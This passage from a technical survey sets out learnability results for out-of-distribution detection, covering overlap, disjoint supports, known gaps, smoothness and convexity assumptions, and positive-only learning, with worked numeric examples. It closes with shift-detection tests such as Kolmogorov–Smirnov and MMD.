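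The condition came from a plot of this kind. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) simulated pairs with and without overlap. They compared the lowest possible risk with the risk of an existing detector based on energy, a score computed from the classifier's logits. Plotted against α, the detector's risk was a straight line in every case, while the lowest possible risk was a straight line only for the pairs without overlap.

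### Why more ID data do not help

In the plankton example, the better rule for the shared interval depended on whether OOD inputs were a minority. ID data can show precisely where ID inputs lie, but not what share of inputs will be OOD. The table gives the error rate of three fixed detectors at different values of α.

| Detector | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
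| Accept up to 1 | 0% | 2% | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| Accept up to 0.9 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Accept up to 0.8 | 20% | 18% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Lowest possible | 0% | 2% | 10% | 2% | 0% |

Each of these detectors achieves the lowest possible risk for some α, but no detector can achieve it for every α. A detector that accepts a fraction a of the shared interval has an ID risk of at least 0.2 × (1 − a) and an OOD risk of at least 0.2 × a, so at least one of the two is 0.1 or more. The lowest possible risk is zero at both ends of the table, so the detector's excess risk is at least 0.1 for some α. Accepting inputs up to 0.9 keeps the excess at or below 0.1 for every α, which is the best any rule can do.

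The same reasoning works for any pair of overlapping distributions. A detector's ID risk and OOD risk add up to at least the shared mass, so its excess risk is at least half the shared mass for some α. For the Gaussians with means 0 and 2, this lower bound is about 0.16. The same bound holds for the average over random training sets of any size.

Fang and colleagues also considered a family that contains just one ID–OOD pair, with every possible α. An algorithm for this family can have complete knowledge of both distributions built in. They proved that detection is learnable in this case if and only if the linear condition holds. When it holds, their proof uses algorithms that ignore the content of the training data and pick a rule according to the number of examples. When overlap breaks the condition, full knowledge of both distributions is still not enough, because the algorithm does not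 know α.

### How far the impossibility extends

Fang and colleagues then considered the family of all possible ID–OOD pairs, which they call the total space. They proved that OOD detection is not learnable there if the algorithm can choose between at least two rules that accept different inputs.

A small example shows why. Two such rules must disagree about some input x, which one accepts and the other rejects. Suppose every ID input and every OOD input is x, and the accepting rule labels x correctly. The accepting rule then has an ID risk of zero and the rejecting rule has an OOD risk of zero, but no rule has both, so the linear condition fails.

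In ordinary supervised learning, unlike in OOD detection, limiting the complexity of the available rules normally guarantees learning for every distribution. But the total space includes OOD inputs that are identical to ID inputs, and nobody would expect a detector to recognise those. The theorem mainly shows that any guarantee requires some restriction on the distributions. Zhang and colleagues concluded something similar from their result about scores.

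A theorem about neural networks is harder to dismiss, because it requires only one overlapping pair. It covers fully connected ReLU networks with one ID class, as well as detectors that threshold a score from such a network, including the largest softmax probability and the energy score. If any pair in the family overlaps, and the family allows every α below 1, detection is not learnable. These networks can come arbitrarily close to zero ID risk and to zero OOD risk, but not with the same rule. The conclusion holds even if every other pair is perfectly separated, because learnability requires success on every pair in the family.

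### Unlearnability under AUC

AUC doesn't depend on α, but the problem remains because the algorithm isn't given the OOD distribution either. Under overlap, the best score for one OOD distribution can be a poor score for another.

Suppose debris can be small as well as large. ID inputs still cover [0, 1] evenly, while large debris covers [0.8, 1.8] and small debris covers [−0.8, 0.2] on the shifted scale, which allows negative values. The best AUC against either kind alone is 0.98. To reach it against large debris, a score must rank inputs below 0.2 above inputs between 0.8 and 1. To reach it against small debris, the score must do the opposite. If the debris is an even mixture of both kinds, the best AUC is 0.96. The AUC against the mixture is the average of the AUCs against the two kinds, so every score falls at least 0.02 short of the best against at least one kind, no matter how much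 ID data is available.

Fang and colleagues turn this into a second linear condition. For two OOD distributions D_O and D_O′ that share an ID distribution, and any weight w from 0 up to but not including 1, it requires

w·sup AUC(D_O) + (1 − w)·sup AUC(D_O′) = sup AUC(w·D_O + (1 − w)·D_O′)

where sup AUC is the highest value that the available scores can reach or approach. In the debris example with w = 1/2, the left side is 0.98 and the right side is 0.96. They proved that the condition is necessary for learning under AUC. They also proved that it fails when the available scores can do as well as any score against each OOD distribution separately, and each distribution overlaps with a part of the ID inputs that the other does not.

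So no algorithm can learn under AUC for all distributions if two of the available scores rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders. The shortfall can be much larger than 0.02. Suppose ID inputs are x or x′ with equal probability, and OOD inputs are either always x or always x′. A score that puts x′ above x has an AUC of 0.75 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. A constant score has an AUC of 0.5 in both. The two AUCs average 0.5 for any score, so every score falls at least 0.25 short of the best in at least one case. Fang and colleagues use a similar pair of OOD distributions, each concentrated on a single point, for their AUC theorem about neural networks.

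Unlike the theorem for risk, the AUC theorem for networks needs two suitable OOD distributions. One overlapping pair is not enough, because if the family contains a single known pair, an algorithm can use the best score for that pair. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their results for AUC are weaker, because their linear condition for AUC is further from being sufficient.

### When the OOD fraction is known

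Garov and Chaudhuri reply that these results depend on how much the learner must achieve without knowing α. They define learnability with α fixed in advance and given to the algorithm, and point out that OOD detection can then be learnable even for some families with overlap.

For example, suppose the known animals cover lengths from 0 to L evenly and the debris covers lengths from 0.8L to 1.8L, where the learner knows this pattern but not L. The longest of n training animals falls short of L by L/(n + 1) on average, so the learner can estimate L to any accuracy given enough animals. It then accepts all lengths up to the estimate if α is below 1/2, and only those up to 0.8 times the estimate if α is above 1/2. Its risk approaches the error floor in both cases. Without α, the learner could still estimate L but wouldn't know which rule to use, and would have to "essentially guess" α, as Garov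 and Chaudhuri put it.

They also proved that knowing α makes no difference to learnability when rules with error arbitrarily close to zero exist for every pair in the family. A rule with a very low ID risk and a very low OOD risk is good at every α. Overlap removes this possibility, and so α matters precisely where the distributions overlap. (Whether an algorithm can learn without overlap is a separate question, and the answer is sometimes no.)

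How precisely the operator must know α depends on the distributions. In the interval example, the operator only needs to know whether OOD inputs are a minority, and it is often reasonable to assume they are. With the two Gaussians, the best threshold falls continuously as α rises, from about 2.1 at α = 0.1 to 1 at α = 0.5 and −0.1 at α = 0.9.

Once the system is running, the operator may also be able to estimate α from a batch of unlabelled inputs, as Garov and Chaudhuri suggest. In the running example, only OOD inputs exceed 1, and 80% of them do. If 8% of incoming inputs exceed 1, then α is about 10%. With 1,000 inputs, the standard error of this estimate is about one percentage point. But the calculation requires knowing that 80% of OOD inputs exceed 1. Otherwise, the 8% only estimates the lowest value α could have, since any number of the remaining inputs might also be OOD. Batches therefore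 help most when the operator already knows something about the OOD distribution, but in the formal problem the learner sees no OOD data.

### Several ID classes

The simplest proof of impossibility uses the fact that "accept all" has no ID risk. With several ID classes, the classifier must also label each accepted input correctly. If the ID classes overlap with each other, some labelling errors are unavoidable, so the lowest ID risk is above zero. Fang and colleagues therefore conjecture that detection is learnable in some special cases with several classes, even when the ID and OOD distributions overlap.

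The linear condition can hold despite overlap. In the running example, suppose the ID inputs belong to two species. Length identifies the species perfectly below 0.8, but between 0.8 and 1 both species are equally common at every length. Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1 and rejecting an ID input has a loss of 0.3. Labelling an ID input in the shared interval has an average loss of 0.5, so rejecting it is better. The rule "reject everything above 0.8" therefore minimises the ID risk, at 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and has an OOD risk of zero. It is the best rule for every α, so the linear condition holds.

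The example depends on a low loss for rejecting ID inputs. If that loss is at least as large as the loss for a wrong label, a plausible label is always better than rejection for ID inputs, because the label is sometimes right. For OOD inputs, rejection is always better. The best treatment of the shared region again depends on α, and overlap breaks the linear condition whenever all rules are available. Fang and colleagues assume losses of this kind in some of their positive results for several classes.

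This also limits some practical advice in the 2022 paper. Fang and colleagues recommend avoiding overlap when there is only one ID class and, if that is impossible, considering a version of the task with several classes. Dividing the ID data into classes doesn't help by itself, because if the classifier can label every ID input correctly, the lowest ID risk is again zero and the original proof applies. Dividing the data can help when the ID inputs that resemble OOD inputs are also hard to label, and the loss for rejecting them is lower than the expected loss for labeling them.

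### Unlearnable does not mean useless

Learnability requires the excess risk to go to zero, so a detector whose risk always stays above the minimum does not meet this requirement, however small the gap. The Gaussians from the previous section with means 10 standard deviations apart are an extreme case. They overlap, so a family that contains them with every α is not learnable in the one-class setting, but a threshold halfway between the means makes fewer than 3 errors in 10 million at every α. The unavoidable gap in the running example is larger, at 0.1, but a suitable score still has an AUC of 0.98.

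The theorems also describe the worst case. An algorithm fails if it does badly on even one pair of distributions in the family. Garov and Chaudhuri observe that when researchers test a detector on a few chosen data sets, no one is picking the hardest pair. They expect that a definition based on average performance would allow more positive results, but they don't prove any. Such a definition would also require some agreement about how likely the different OOD distributions are, and Zhang and colleagues' result shows how much depends on that choice.

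Garov and Chaudhuri also question whether errors in the shared region are the right ones to count. A deterministic classifier gives identical inputs the same label, whatever their origin. They suggest judging a detector partly by whether the distribution of the inputs it accepts is close to the ID distribution. This could suit a system whose classifier gives sensible answers on OOD inputs that closely resemble ID inputs. It would help the plankton team less, since debris that looks exactly like an animal still adds to the count.

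## The view that disjoint supports are not enough

If the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap, a detector with zero error exists, but the developer has to find it using training data that contain only ID inputs. Suppose two animals in the training data measure 0.31 and 0.33. An object of length 0.32 could be another animal, or, if no animal has a length very close to 0.32, it could be a kind of debris that always measures exactly 0.32. The training data could look the same in both cases. To choose between them, the developer needs a further assumption about where OOD inputs can lie.

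The literature usually starts from the assumption that the ID and OOD supports are disjoint, meaning that no point belongs to both. This assumption is slightly stronger than a lack of overlap, as the touching intervals showed earlier, but it doesn't make detection learnable.

### Too few rules for too many possibilities

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a class of rules is. A class shatters a set of points if its rules can produce every possible division of the points into accepted and rejected ones. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. For example, the rules of the form "accept everything between a and b" have VC dimension 2. They can accept both, either one or neither of two points, but they can't accept the outer two of three points and reject the middle one.

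In ordinary supervised learning with two labels, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Fang and colleagues proved that OOD detection, by contrast, is not learnable over the family of all pairs with disjoint supports if the VC dimension is finite. The theorem needs two mild conditions, that some rule rejects each input and that there is no limit to how many inputs a single rule can accept.

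A counting argument shows why. Take 100 points that a single rule accepts. Any subset of them could be the ID inputs, and any one of the remaining points could be the only OOD input. The linear condition from the previous section then requires a nearly error-free rule for each pair of subset and OOD point. The learner sees only the subset and doesn't know which remaining point is OOD, so its rule must accept nearly all of the subset and reject nearly all of the rest. There are about 10³⁰ subsets, but a class with VC dimension 10 can divide 100 points in at most about 2 × 10¹³ ways. Even if each division may be wrong about five points, the class covers fewer than 2 × 10²¹ subsets, so most subsets have no suitable rule. The same argument works for any finite VC dimension once the number of points is large enough.

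A ReLU network of fixed size has a finite VC dimension, so the theorem applies to it. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable over all disjoint pairs with some fully connected network architecture if and only if the input space is finite. This assumes that the loss for rejecting an ID input is at least as large as the loss for mislabeling it. The result also covers detectors that threshold a softmax or energy score, and a matching theorem covers AUC. On a finite input space, a large enough network can divide the inputs in every possible way. Fang and colleagues showed that with one ID class, the learner needs all of these divisions except possibly the one that rejects every input.

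Digital images form a finite space, but learning over all disjoint pairs in that space would require far more data than anyone could collect. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels per colour. Garov and Chaudhuri proved a "no free lunch" theorem for finite spaces. If the learner sees at most a third as many examples as there are possible inputs, its expected risk on some disjoint pair is at least min(α, (1 − α)/2), where α is the probability that a test input is OOD. This bound is 25% when α is one half. In the proof, two thirds of the points in the space are ID, so the learner has seen at most half of the ID points and can't distinguish the rest from OOD points.

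### When ID and OOD inputs fill the whole space

Detection becomes easier if every part of the input space contains either ID or OOD inputs. Fang and colleagues make this precise with a fixed measure μ, such as area, that gives the whole space a finite size. They require an equal mixture of ID and OOD inputs to have a density between 1/b and b everywhere on the support of μ, for some fixed number b. If the class also contains an error-free rule for every pair and has a finite VC dimension (or, for several labels, a finite Natarajan dimension), detection is learnable, and the excess risk can shrink almost as fast as 1/√n.

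The lower limit on the density is what removes the puzzle of the 0.32-millimetre object. It leaves no empty regions, so any region without ID inputs must contain OOD inputs. With one ID class, the learner can choose the smallest region in the class that contains all the training data. Suppose this region misses a share r of ID inputs. The ID density is at least 2/b wherever ID inputs occur, so the missed part has size at most br/2. The chosen region is no larger than the true ID region, so the wrongly accepted part is no larger than the missed part. The OOD density is at most 2b, so the share of OOD inputs accepted is at most

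2b × br/2 = b²r

With b = 2, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% guarantees that the detector misses at most 0.4% of OOD inputs.

This assumption could suit a sorting machine that handles objects of every length in a known range, but it suits photographs less well. Most possible arrays of pixel values look like noise and occur in neither distribution, so the developer would need to know in advance a measure concentrated on the images that do occur.

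An error-free rule can be necessary for detection to be learnable. In their 2022 paper, Fang and colleagues considered ReLU networks and score-based detectors with one ID class, under the same density limits. In this setting, if the class of rules contains a best rule for each pair, detection is learnable exactly when the class contains an error-free rule for every pair.

Fang and colleagues also proved a positive result for families with finitely many ID distributions on a bounded input space. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each ID distribution, a single rule comes arbitrarily close to the lowest ID risk and to the lowest OOD risk for every possible OOD partner. The learner only has to work out which ID distribution on the list produced the data. They argue that this matches practice because researchers have only finitely many data sets. But the theorem requires knowing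 that the inputs come from one of a finite list of distributions, and having finitely many data sets does not establish that.

### Uniform and non-uniform learnability

All of these results require one bound on the excess risk to hold for every pair in the family. Garov and Chaudhuri call this standard uniform learnability and compare it with a weaker one. Both assume that α is known. Detection is uniformly learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of training inputs is enough for every pair. It is non-uniformly learnable if some algorithm with its own rule for when to stop drawing ID inputs stops with probability 1 and then reaches the desired accuracy with the desired confidence. The number of draws need not have an upper limit that holds across all pairs.

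The weaker version has a practical drawback, because nobody can know before collecting the data how much they will need. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) questions whether non-uniform learnability is a useful notion even in supervised learning. Garov and Chaudhuri's definition is more useful than one that only guarantees success after some unknown number of examples, because it requires the algorithm to determine when it has enough. It still doesn't help a team that has 50,000 images and can't get more.

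### The hidden gap

Garov and Chaudhuri proved that disjoint supports don't guarantee even non-uniform learnability, whatever class of rules the learner uses. If α is the fraction of inputs that are OOD, no learner can keep its expected risk below α(1 − α) on every pair of in-distribution and OOD distributions with disjoint supports. This bound is 25% when half of all inputs are OOD.

The proof starts with ID inputs spread evenly over [0, 1]. A non-uniform learner eventually stops, so there is some number M of draws that it almost never exceeds on this distribution. The proof then cuts a gap of width ε in [0, 1] and moves every input that would have fallen into the gap to the point 3. All M draws miss the gap with probability at least 1 − Mε, which is 99.9% if M is 1,000 and ε is one millionth. When they all miss, the learner receives the same data as before and outputs the same rule.

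Let every OOD input equal a single point y inside the gap, so that the supports are disjoint. Let q(y) be the probability that the learner accepts y after training on the original, gapless distribution. If it trains on the distribution with the gap instead, it accepts y with almost the same probability, so its risk is at least α·q(y), apart from an error that vanishes as ε shrinks. If the risk never exceeds λ, then q(y) is at most λ/α. The gap could be anywhere, so this holds for every y between 0 and 1.

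But the ID inputs come from the same interval, so the learner accepts at most a share λ/α of them. Its risk is therefore at least (1 − α)(1 − λ/α). Since the risk never exceeds λ,

λ ≥ (1 − α)(1 − λ/α), and hence λ ≥ α(1 − α)

A small change to the last step gives a stronger bound. The learner makes both kinds of error on the same pair, so its risk on that pair is about (1 − α)(1 − q̄) + α·q(y), where q̄ is the average of q over [0, 1]. Some y has q(y) ≥ q̄, and for that y the risk is at least min(α, 1 − α). A system with no training data can match this bound by accepting everything when α is below 1/2 and rejecting everything otherwise, so in the worst case the training data don't lower the risk.

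Garov and Chaudhuri note that the construction also works without the single point y, using distributions that have densities. For example, the OOD inputs could cover a short interval in the middle of the gap, and the displaced ID inputs could cover a short interval around 3. The density limits in Fang and colleagues' positive result still rule the construction out, because OOD inputs confined to a gap of width ε must have a density of at least 1/ε somewhere. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a similar argument against detectors that reset their thresholds using unlabelled inputs, constructing two situations that produce the same data but need different answers.

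The hidden gap also refutes a conjecture that Garov and Chaudhuri attribute to Fang and colleagues, that OOD detection is learnable whenever a class of rules meets two conditions. The class must be learnable in ordinary supervised learning, and for every pair of ID and OOD distributions, some rule in it must come arbitrarily close to both the lowest ID risk and the lowest OOD risk. The counterexample is a class of rules that each accept all of [0, 1] except one point. Its VC dimension is 1, because no rule rejects two points in [0, 1]. As printed, these rules also reject the point 3, so they aren't quite error-free on the gapped distributions. Adding 3 to every accepted set fixes this and leaves the VC dimension at 1. The class then contains an error-free rule for every pair, but no learner can find it.

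### A known gap between the supports

The hidden gap is a problem because an OOD input can lie arbitrarily close to ID inputs. Suppose instead that the two supports are more than a known distance τ apart, a setting Fang and colleagues call τ-far-OOD detection. An input within τ of a training input then can't be OOD, so the learner can accept all such inputs and reject the rest. This detector can wrongly reject ID inputs, but it never accepts an OOD input.

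For example, suppose the ID inputs cover [0, 1] evenly and τ is 0.1, so that OOD inputs lie below −0.1 or above 1.1. Divide [0, 1] into ten cells of width 0.1. If a cell contains a training input, the detector accepts the whole cell. A new ID input can cause a false alarm only if none of the n training inputs fell into its cell, which has probability 0.9ⁿ. With 44 training inputs, the expected false-alarm rate is therefore at most 0.97%, and there are no misses. This bound is loose because the balls also reach into neighbouring cells. An exact calculation shows that 24 training inputs are enough to keep the rate below 1%.

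If the ID inputs are unevenly distributed, rare cells take longer to fill. For any ID distribution on M cells, the expected false-alarm rate after n training inputs is at most M/(e·n), where e ≈ 2.718. With ten cells, 368 training inputs guarantee an expected rate of at most 1%. The proof by Garov and Chaudhuri limits the probability of drawing a training set that gives a high false-alarm rate, rather than limiting the average rate. Applied to ten cells, it gives a rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence after about 5,300 training inputs.

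These numbers don't depend on the ID distribution, so learning is uniform if the diameter of the ID support is below a known limit. Fang and colleagues had already noted that detection is learnable with a gap if the whole input space is compact (closed and bounded, for inputs described by finitely many numbers). They add that an existing detector based on distances to the nearest training inputs succeeds there. The union of balls is the simplest such detector, with τ as the threshold on the distance to the single nearest training input.

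Without a limit on the diameter, learning is only non-uniform. The points 2τ, 4τ, 6τ, ... are all more than τ apart, and each could be either ID or OOD. However many training inputs the learner has, the family contains a pair with far more ID points than the learner has seen, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies. A non-uniform learner avoids this by first measuring how widely the ID inputs spread. It takes the distance from the first training input to the furthest of the next few hundred as a radius, then treats the ball of that radius as a bounded problem. For a target risk of 1% and 95% confidence, 738 draws are enough for the first step. The number needed for the second step depends on the radius and has no upper limit.

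Garov and Chaudhuri also give a general method for deciding when the learner can stop. Because the detector never accepts an OOD input, the learner only needs to measure false alarms, which it can do with fresh ID inputs alone. If the detector accepts 459 of these in a row, the learner can conclude with 99% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%. If it repeats the check after each failure, it needs stronger evidence each time.

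The guarantee depends on τ, which can't be determined from the training data. If debris lengths start at 1.05 and the developer sets τ to 0.1, a training animal of length 1 makes the detector accept all debris up to length 1.1.

### How the number of cells grows with dimension

In more than one dimension, a cell must be small enough that any two of its points are within τ of each other. In k dimensions, a cube meets this condition if its sides are at most τ/√k. With τ = 0.1, the unit square needs 15 × 15 = 225 cells, the unit cube needs 18³ = 5,832, and the ten-dimensional cube needs 32¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵. If the ID inputs are evenly distributed, bringing the cell bound below 1% takes about 1,000 training inputs in two dimensions, 27,000 in three and 5 × 10¹⁵ in ten. Colour images of 32 by 32 pixels have 3,072 dimensions, so they need about 10⁸⁴³⁰ cells.

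The number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension, even if the gap τ grows in proportion to the distance between opposite corners of the unit cube. In 3,072 dimensions that distance is about 55, so a gap of 0.1 is tiny by comparison. Increasing τ to about 5.5 would still require ten cells along each dimension, or 10³⁰⁷² in total. Garov and Chaudhuri describe the learner as having polynomial sample complexity, which is true for a fixed number of dimensions.

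Only the cells that ID inputs reach count towards the bound. If the ID inputs lie along a smooth curve of length 1, about ten short pieces cover it even in 3,072 dimensions, and 368 training inputs are again enough. The learner doesn't need to know where the curve is. The theory could explain good results on images if the images, or a network's internal features of them, have a simple enough structure. The gap must also exist in the features. In the experiment with airplanes, cats and trucks described earlier, the network gave dogs and cats very similar features, so a large gap between the pictures would not have helped.

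The formal definition of far OOD also differs from the everyday one. Valdenegro-Toro describes far-OOD inputs as far from the training set and very easy to detect, and near-OOD inputs as close to it and easily confused with ID inputs. In the formal definition, any fixed τ above zero, however small, counts as far, and detection may still need an impossible amount of data.

### Densities that change gradually

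A fixed gap isn't the only way to prevent the hidden-gap problem. A density f is Hölder continuous if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C·|x − y|^γ

for all x and y, where C and γ are constants. This limits how quickly the density can change. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that detection with disjoint supports is learnable if either the ID density or the OOD density satisfies this condition with known constants. As before, learning is uniform if the ID support has a known maximum diameter, and otherwise only non-uniform.

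The OOD density is zero at every training input, and if it is Hölder continuous, it can only rise gradually from there. The learner divides the space into small cells and accepts each cell that contains a training input. For example, suppose the ID inputs lie in [0, 1], with γ = 1 and C = 4. In an accepted cell of width w, the OOD density is at most 4w, so the cell contains at most 4w² of the OOD probability. There are 1/w cells, so the detector accepts at most a fraction 4w of OOD inputs. The learner needs 400 cells to reduce this bound to 1%. To guarantee an expected false-alarm rate of 1% as well, it needs about 15,000 training inputs, compared with 368 when there was a known gap of 0.1.

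If the ID density is Hölder continuous, the learner counts the training inputs in each cell and accepts only cells with many, because a cell that contains a point of the OOD support can have only a low ID density. The rejected cells together hold little of the ID probability. The gap can't stay hidden here because the ID density can't drop abruptly from 1 to zero and back. With γ = 1 and C = 4, the dip must be at least 0.5 wide, so the learner will find it with enough training data.

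These results give guarantees without requiring a minimum distance between the supports, a setting that Garov and Chaudhuri describe as near-OOD detection. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that most standard distributions meet the smoothness condition, including the Gaussian, beta and exponential. A Gaussian does meet it, but its support is the whole space, so no OOD support can be disjoint from it. The exponential density jumps at zero, so it isn't Hölder continuous on the whole line.

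### Convex supports

Another option is to assume something about the shape of the ID support, such as convexity. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A convex ID support contains the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest convex set containing the data. If the supports are also disjoint, a learner that accepts only inputs in the hull never accepts an OOD input.

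On a line, the hull is the interval from the smallest training input to the largest. A new ID input falls outside this interval only if it is the smallest or largest of all n + 1 inputs, which has probability at most 2/(n + 1). With 199 training inputs, the expected false-alarm rate is therefore at most 1%. This bound holds for any ID distribution, so learning is uniform even when the gap and diameter are unknown.

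In two or more dimensions, if the ID distribution has a density, a new input falls outside the hull exactly when it would be a corner of the hull of all n + 1 inputs. By symmetry, the false-alarm rate is that hull's expected number of corners divided by n + 1. A hull on a line has only two corners, but in the plane almost every input can be a corner. For example, if the ID support is a disc with nearly all of the probability on its rim, every new input on the rim is a corner, so the learner rejects it.

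Garov and Chaudhuri use this disc to show that convexity alone doesn't make detection learnable, even non-uniformly. A straight cut removes a thin slice from the edge of the disc, and an OOD input sits on the removed part of the rim. The remaining shape is still convex, and the cut almost never shows in the training data, so the earlier argument and the bound α(1 − α) apply. Their printed proof moves the slice's probability to a point outside the disc, which makes the support non-convex. Moving it to the centre instead fixes the proof.

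The rim can't cause this problem if the ID distribution has a density with respect to area or volume, because the boundary of a convex set has zero volume. The hull then eventually covers nearly all of the ID probability, so detection is non-uniformly learnable. It isn't uniformly learnable, even with a known diameter. For example, nearly all ID inputs could be concentrated in tiny regions around some of the corners of a regular polygon with a huge number of corners. The hull of the corners seen so far doesn't reach the others, any of which could be OOD. Dimension also matters, because in 3,072 dimensions the hull of 3,072 training inputs has zero volume, so the detector rejects every new ID input if the distribution has a density.

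The table shows the strongest kind of learning that Garov and Chaudhuri's results guarantee under each assumption. The rows for convex supports apply to two or more dimensions.

| Added to disjoint supports | No limit on ID diameter | Known limit on ID diameter | Accepted region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None | – |
| Gap larger than a known τ | Non-uniform | Uniform | Balls around training inputs |
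| Hölder-continuous OOD density | Non-uniform | Uniform | Small cells with a training input |
| Hölder-continuous ID density | Non-uniform | Uniform | Small cells with many training inputs |
| Convex ID support | None | None | – |
| Convex ID support and an ID density | Non-uniform | Non-uniform | Convex hull of training inputs |

These results cover only the choice between accepting and rejecting. With disjoint supports, a learner can build a full classifier by training a detector and a classifier separately, then applying the classifier to whatever the detector accepts. When the supports overlap, this can fail even if both parts are optimal. In an example by Garov and Chaudhuri, two equally common ID classes and the OOD inputs all have the same distribution, and 40% of inputs are OOD. The best detector accepts everything, since most inputs are ID. The classifier then mislabels half of the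 ID inputs, so the total error rate is 70%, compared with 60% for rejecting everything.

### Learning from positive examples alone

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) connects these results to the older problem of learning from positive examples only. The paper points out that OOD detection with one ID class is a form of this problem. The true ID region belongs to a known class of regions. The learner sees examples from inside the region, but the test also includes inputs from outside it, which can follow any distribution.

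The central idea is the closure of the training data, which is the intersection of all regions in the class that contain the data. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) explains that these are exactly the points that must be positive given the sample. Any other point lies outside at least one region that fits the data. A detector that accepts only the closure therefore never accepts an OOD input. Garov and Chaudhuri's general procedure follows the same principle, and their balls and convex hulls are practical versions of it.

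According to a 1989 theorem that Ben-David and colleagues restate, a learner that may output any region can succeed uniformly if and only if the finite intersections of regions in the class have a finite VC dimension. This explains why the conjecture is false. The class of sets with one point missing has VC dimension 1, but intersections of these sets can leave out any finite collection of points, so their VC dimension is infinite. Half-planes are easy to learn from examples on both sides of the line, but they fail for a similar reason, since their intersections include polygons with any number of corners.

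Boxes with sides parallel to the axes show how much a strong assumption about shape can help. The intersection of two boxes is another box (or empty), and the VC dimension in k dimensions is 2k. A learner that accepts the smallest box around n training inputs has an expected false-alarm rate of at most 2k/(n + 1). Even in 3,072 dimensions, about 614,000 training inputs bring this bound to 1%, whereas the union of balls could need more than 10³⁰⁰⁰. But ID images are unlikely to fill a box that contains no other images.

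Ben-David and colleagues mainly study proper learners, which must output a region from the class, and the closure may not be in the class. In one of their examples, the regions are {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} with i at least 3. If the training data contain only 1s and 2s, with many of each, the closure is {1, 2}, which isn't an allowed output. The learner can instead output {1, 2, i}, with i chosen at random from a long list of N numbers. Any given OOD number then has at most a 1/N chance of being accepted.

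They proved that this strategy works in general exactly when two conditions hold. The class must have a finite VC dimension, and for any small η there must be a list of regions that fit the data such that no point outside the closure is in more than a fraction η of them. The length of the list may depend on η but not on the training data. The random choice is sometimes essential, since some classes have a randomised proper learner but no deterministic one. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* proves that the standard axioms of mathematics can sometimes neither prove nor disprove that a deterministic proper learner exists.

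The difference between proper and unrestricted learners contradicts Garov and Chaudhuri's claim that learnability doesn't depend on which class of rules the learner uses, as long as the class contains an error-free rule for every pair. Their proof shows only that if a learner restricted to such a class can succeed, so can one that may output any rule. Ben-David and colleagues found that the converse can fail. This matters for neural networks because a network with a fixed architecture can produce only certain accepted regions.

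Ben-David and colleagues also strengthened the negative result about VC dimension. They constructed a class with VC dimension 1 that has a proper learner whose error goes to zero on every fixed pair, but has no non-uniform proper learner. They call a learner non-uniform if the number of examples it needs may depend on the true region but not on the distributions. Assumptions about the distributions can again help. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, whose work they cite, give methods for learning every class of finite VC dimension from positive examples if the distribution meets a mild smoothness condition. It is still an open problem to describe exactly which classes proper learners can learn non-uniformly.

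## The view that overlap is needed to measure and correct a shift

Overlap makes a shift harder to detect, but it helps in estimating how well a classifier will work on new inputs. Where new inputs resemble training inputs, the training labels are evidence about the new labels. Estimates for other inputs have to rely on assumptions, because the training data contain no such evidence about them.

Let p be the density of the training inputs and q the density of the new ones. The new inputs here usually belong to classes the classifier was trained on, unlike most OOD inputs.

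### Noticing a shift

It is possible to detect that a batch has shifted with or without overlap. In the running example, new inputs cover [0.8, 1.8] instead of [0, 1], so a single input above 1 is enough to reveal the shift. With three new inputs, the probability of getting at least one above 1 is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%.

When both distributions are Gaussian, no single input can prove that a shift has occurred, but a batch can leave little doubt. Suppose training inputs have mean 0, new inputs have mean 0.5, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A detector that judges one input at a time has an AUC of about 0.64. The mean of 100 inputs has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the two possible means are five standard deviations apart. A rule that signals a shift when the batch mean exceeds 0.25 has a false alarm rate and a miss rate of about 0.6% each.

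These rules assume that both distributions are known. An operator normally has only a sample from each and needs a two-sample test to decide whether the samples differ by more than chance would explain. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several such tests in *Failing Loudly*, using small images that they had altered in various ways.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks at one feature at a time, such as the brightness of one pixel. For each value z, it compares the shares of the two samples that lie at or below z, and it uses the largest gap:

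Z = max over z of |F_train(z) − F_new(z)|

In the running example, the gap between the true distributions is 0.8, at z = 0.8. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. Testing K features gives K chances of a false alarm, so the operator signals a shift only if at least one p-value is below 0.05/K. This rule, the Bonferroni correction, keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

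Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. It uses a similarity score k that is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for distant ones:

MMD² = (average k within the training sample) + (average k within the new sample) − 2 × (average k between the samples)

If nothing has changed, inputs are about as similar between the samples as within them, and the result is close to zero. To find the p-value, the operator repeatedly shuffles the inputs between the two samples, recomputes the result, and counts how often it is at least as large as the original.

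The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's ability to detect a shift depends more on the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions than on whether the distributions overlap. In the earlier coin-toss example, the scaled count of heads minus tails doesn't overlap with a standard Gaussian. But after 10,000 tosses, the largest gap is only about 0.004, so the test needs on the order of 100,000 inputs to detect the difference.

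### How large a batch must be

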